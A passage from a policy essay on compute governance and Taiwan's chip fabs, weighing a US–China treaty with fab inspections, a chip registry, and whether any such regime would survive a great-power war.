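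The remaining fix is to include Taiwan in a US–China agreement. MIRI recognises that any treaty has to deal with the island, and suggests following the example of the NPT. Taiwan observes that treaty and accepts inspections, although most governments do not recognise it as a state. Inspectors could enter TSMC's fabs on similar terms without either side having to settle the island's status. Washington and Beijing might also promise not to interfere with the fabs or their shipments. They could raise this when they draw up the "joint guardrails" on AI that Trump and Xi have planned. Limits on American AI would also lower *R* in the earlier inequality, which would weaken Beijing's motive for an attack.

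Taiwan would bear much of the burden. Its most valuable company would have to admit inspectors, perhaps including Chinese ones, to buildings full of trade secrets. Its government might have no vote on the terms, and many Taiwanese would see talks between Washington and Beijing about the island's industry as the start of a larger deal made without them. The United States would give up its lead in AI, as the treaty's drafters concede. Beijing would have to accept limits on its own AI development and stop treating the fabs as a domestic matter. It could also sign the treaty, learn how the fabs work and break the treaty later.

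A registry and functions for installed chips seem the best first investments, because they have some use in all five situations and don't require moving a fab. Building fabs abroad is worthwhile mainly for the chips they would supply. The toolmakers' leverage matters most if Beijing takes over a working TSMC, so the Dutch, Japanese and American governments would need to agree in advance on how to use it. Terms between Washington and Beijing on Taiwan could achieve more than any of these, but they depend on a level of trust that the two governments do not yet have.

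### Would any regime survive a great-power war?

A sceptic could reply that this planning is pointless, because no compute governance regime would survive a war between the United States and China. Each government would expel the other's inspectors, take whatever chips it needed and train any model that might help it win.

The sceptic is probably right about joint limits and treaty inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Washington has worked with Moscow and Beijing to control weapons of mass destruction because its own safety depended on it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Washington started the Nunn–Lugar programme, which helped secure the weapons and materials left behind. These cases show that rivals can cooperate, but the countries were not fighting each other at the time, so we can learn little from them about whether enemies would cooperate during a war.

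But the objection covers fewer cases than it seems to. A quarantine, a blockade that Washington did not challenge, or a forced settlement would all put the fabs at risk without a great-power war. Beijing is most likely to gain working fabs if the United States does not fight, and compute governance would then be under the greatest strain. Suppliers would have to decide whether to keep serving TSMC, and governments whether to buy from it, while ordinary trade and diplomacy continued.

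Some tools would also keep working during a war. American cloud companies could still check their customers, since neither side would want terrorists or criminal groups to use powerful AI against it. Governments could also monitor one another without permission. According to Belfield, the first major arms control agreements, in the early 1970s, relied on satellites, overflights, seismographs and spies because the Soviet Union had objected to inspections on its territory. Satellites can find a large data centre or a working fab today, but they cannot show what the chips inside are computing.

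Records of how many chips each side had before the war would help negotiators judge whether later declarations were plausible. Such a record-keeping system would be hard to build from scratch during a crisis. According to Belfield, the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its inspection model. For the same reason, Barnett and Scher argue that governments should build the means to halt AI development before they decide whether to use them.

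The objection is harder to answer if even a short lapse could do permanent damage. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but running it takes only a few. He thinks it would be almost impossible to undo the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, because no state could prove to the others that it had deleted every copy. If either side trained one during a war, inspectors would afterwards have to find every small group of chips that could run it, and they couldn't locate those chips from a count of what TSMC's fabs had produced.
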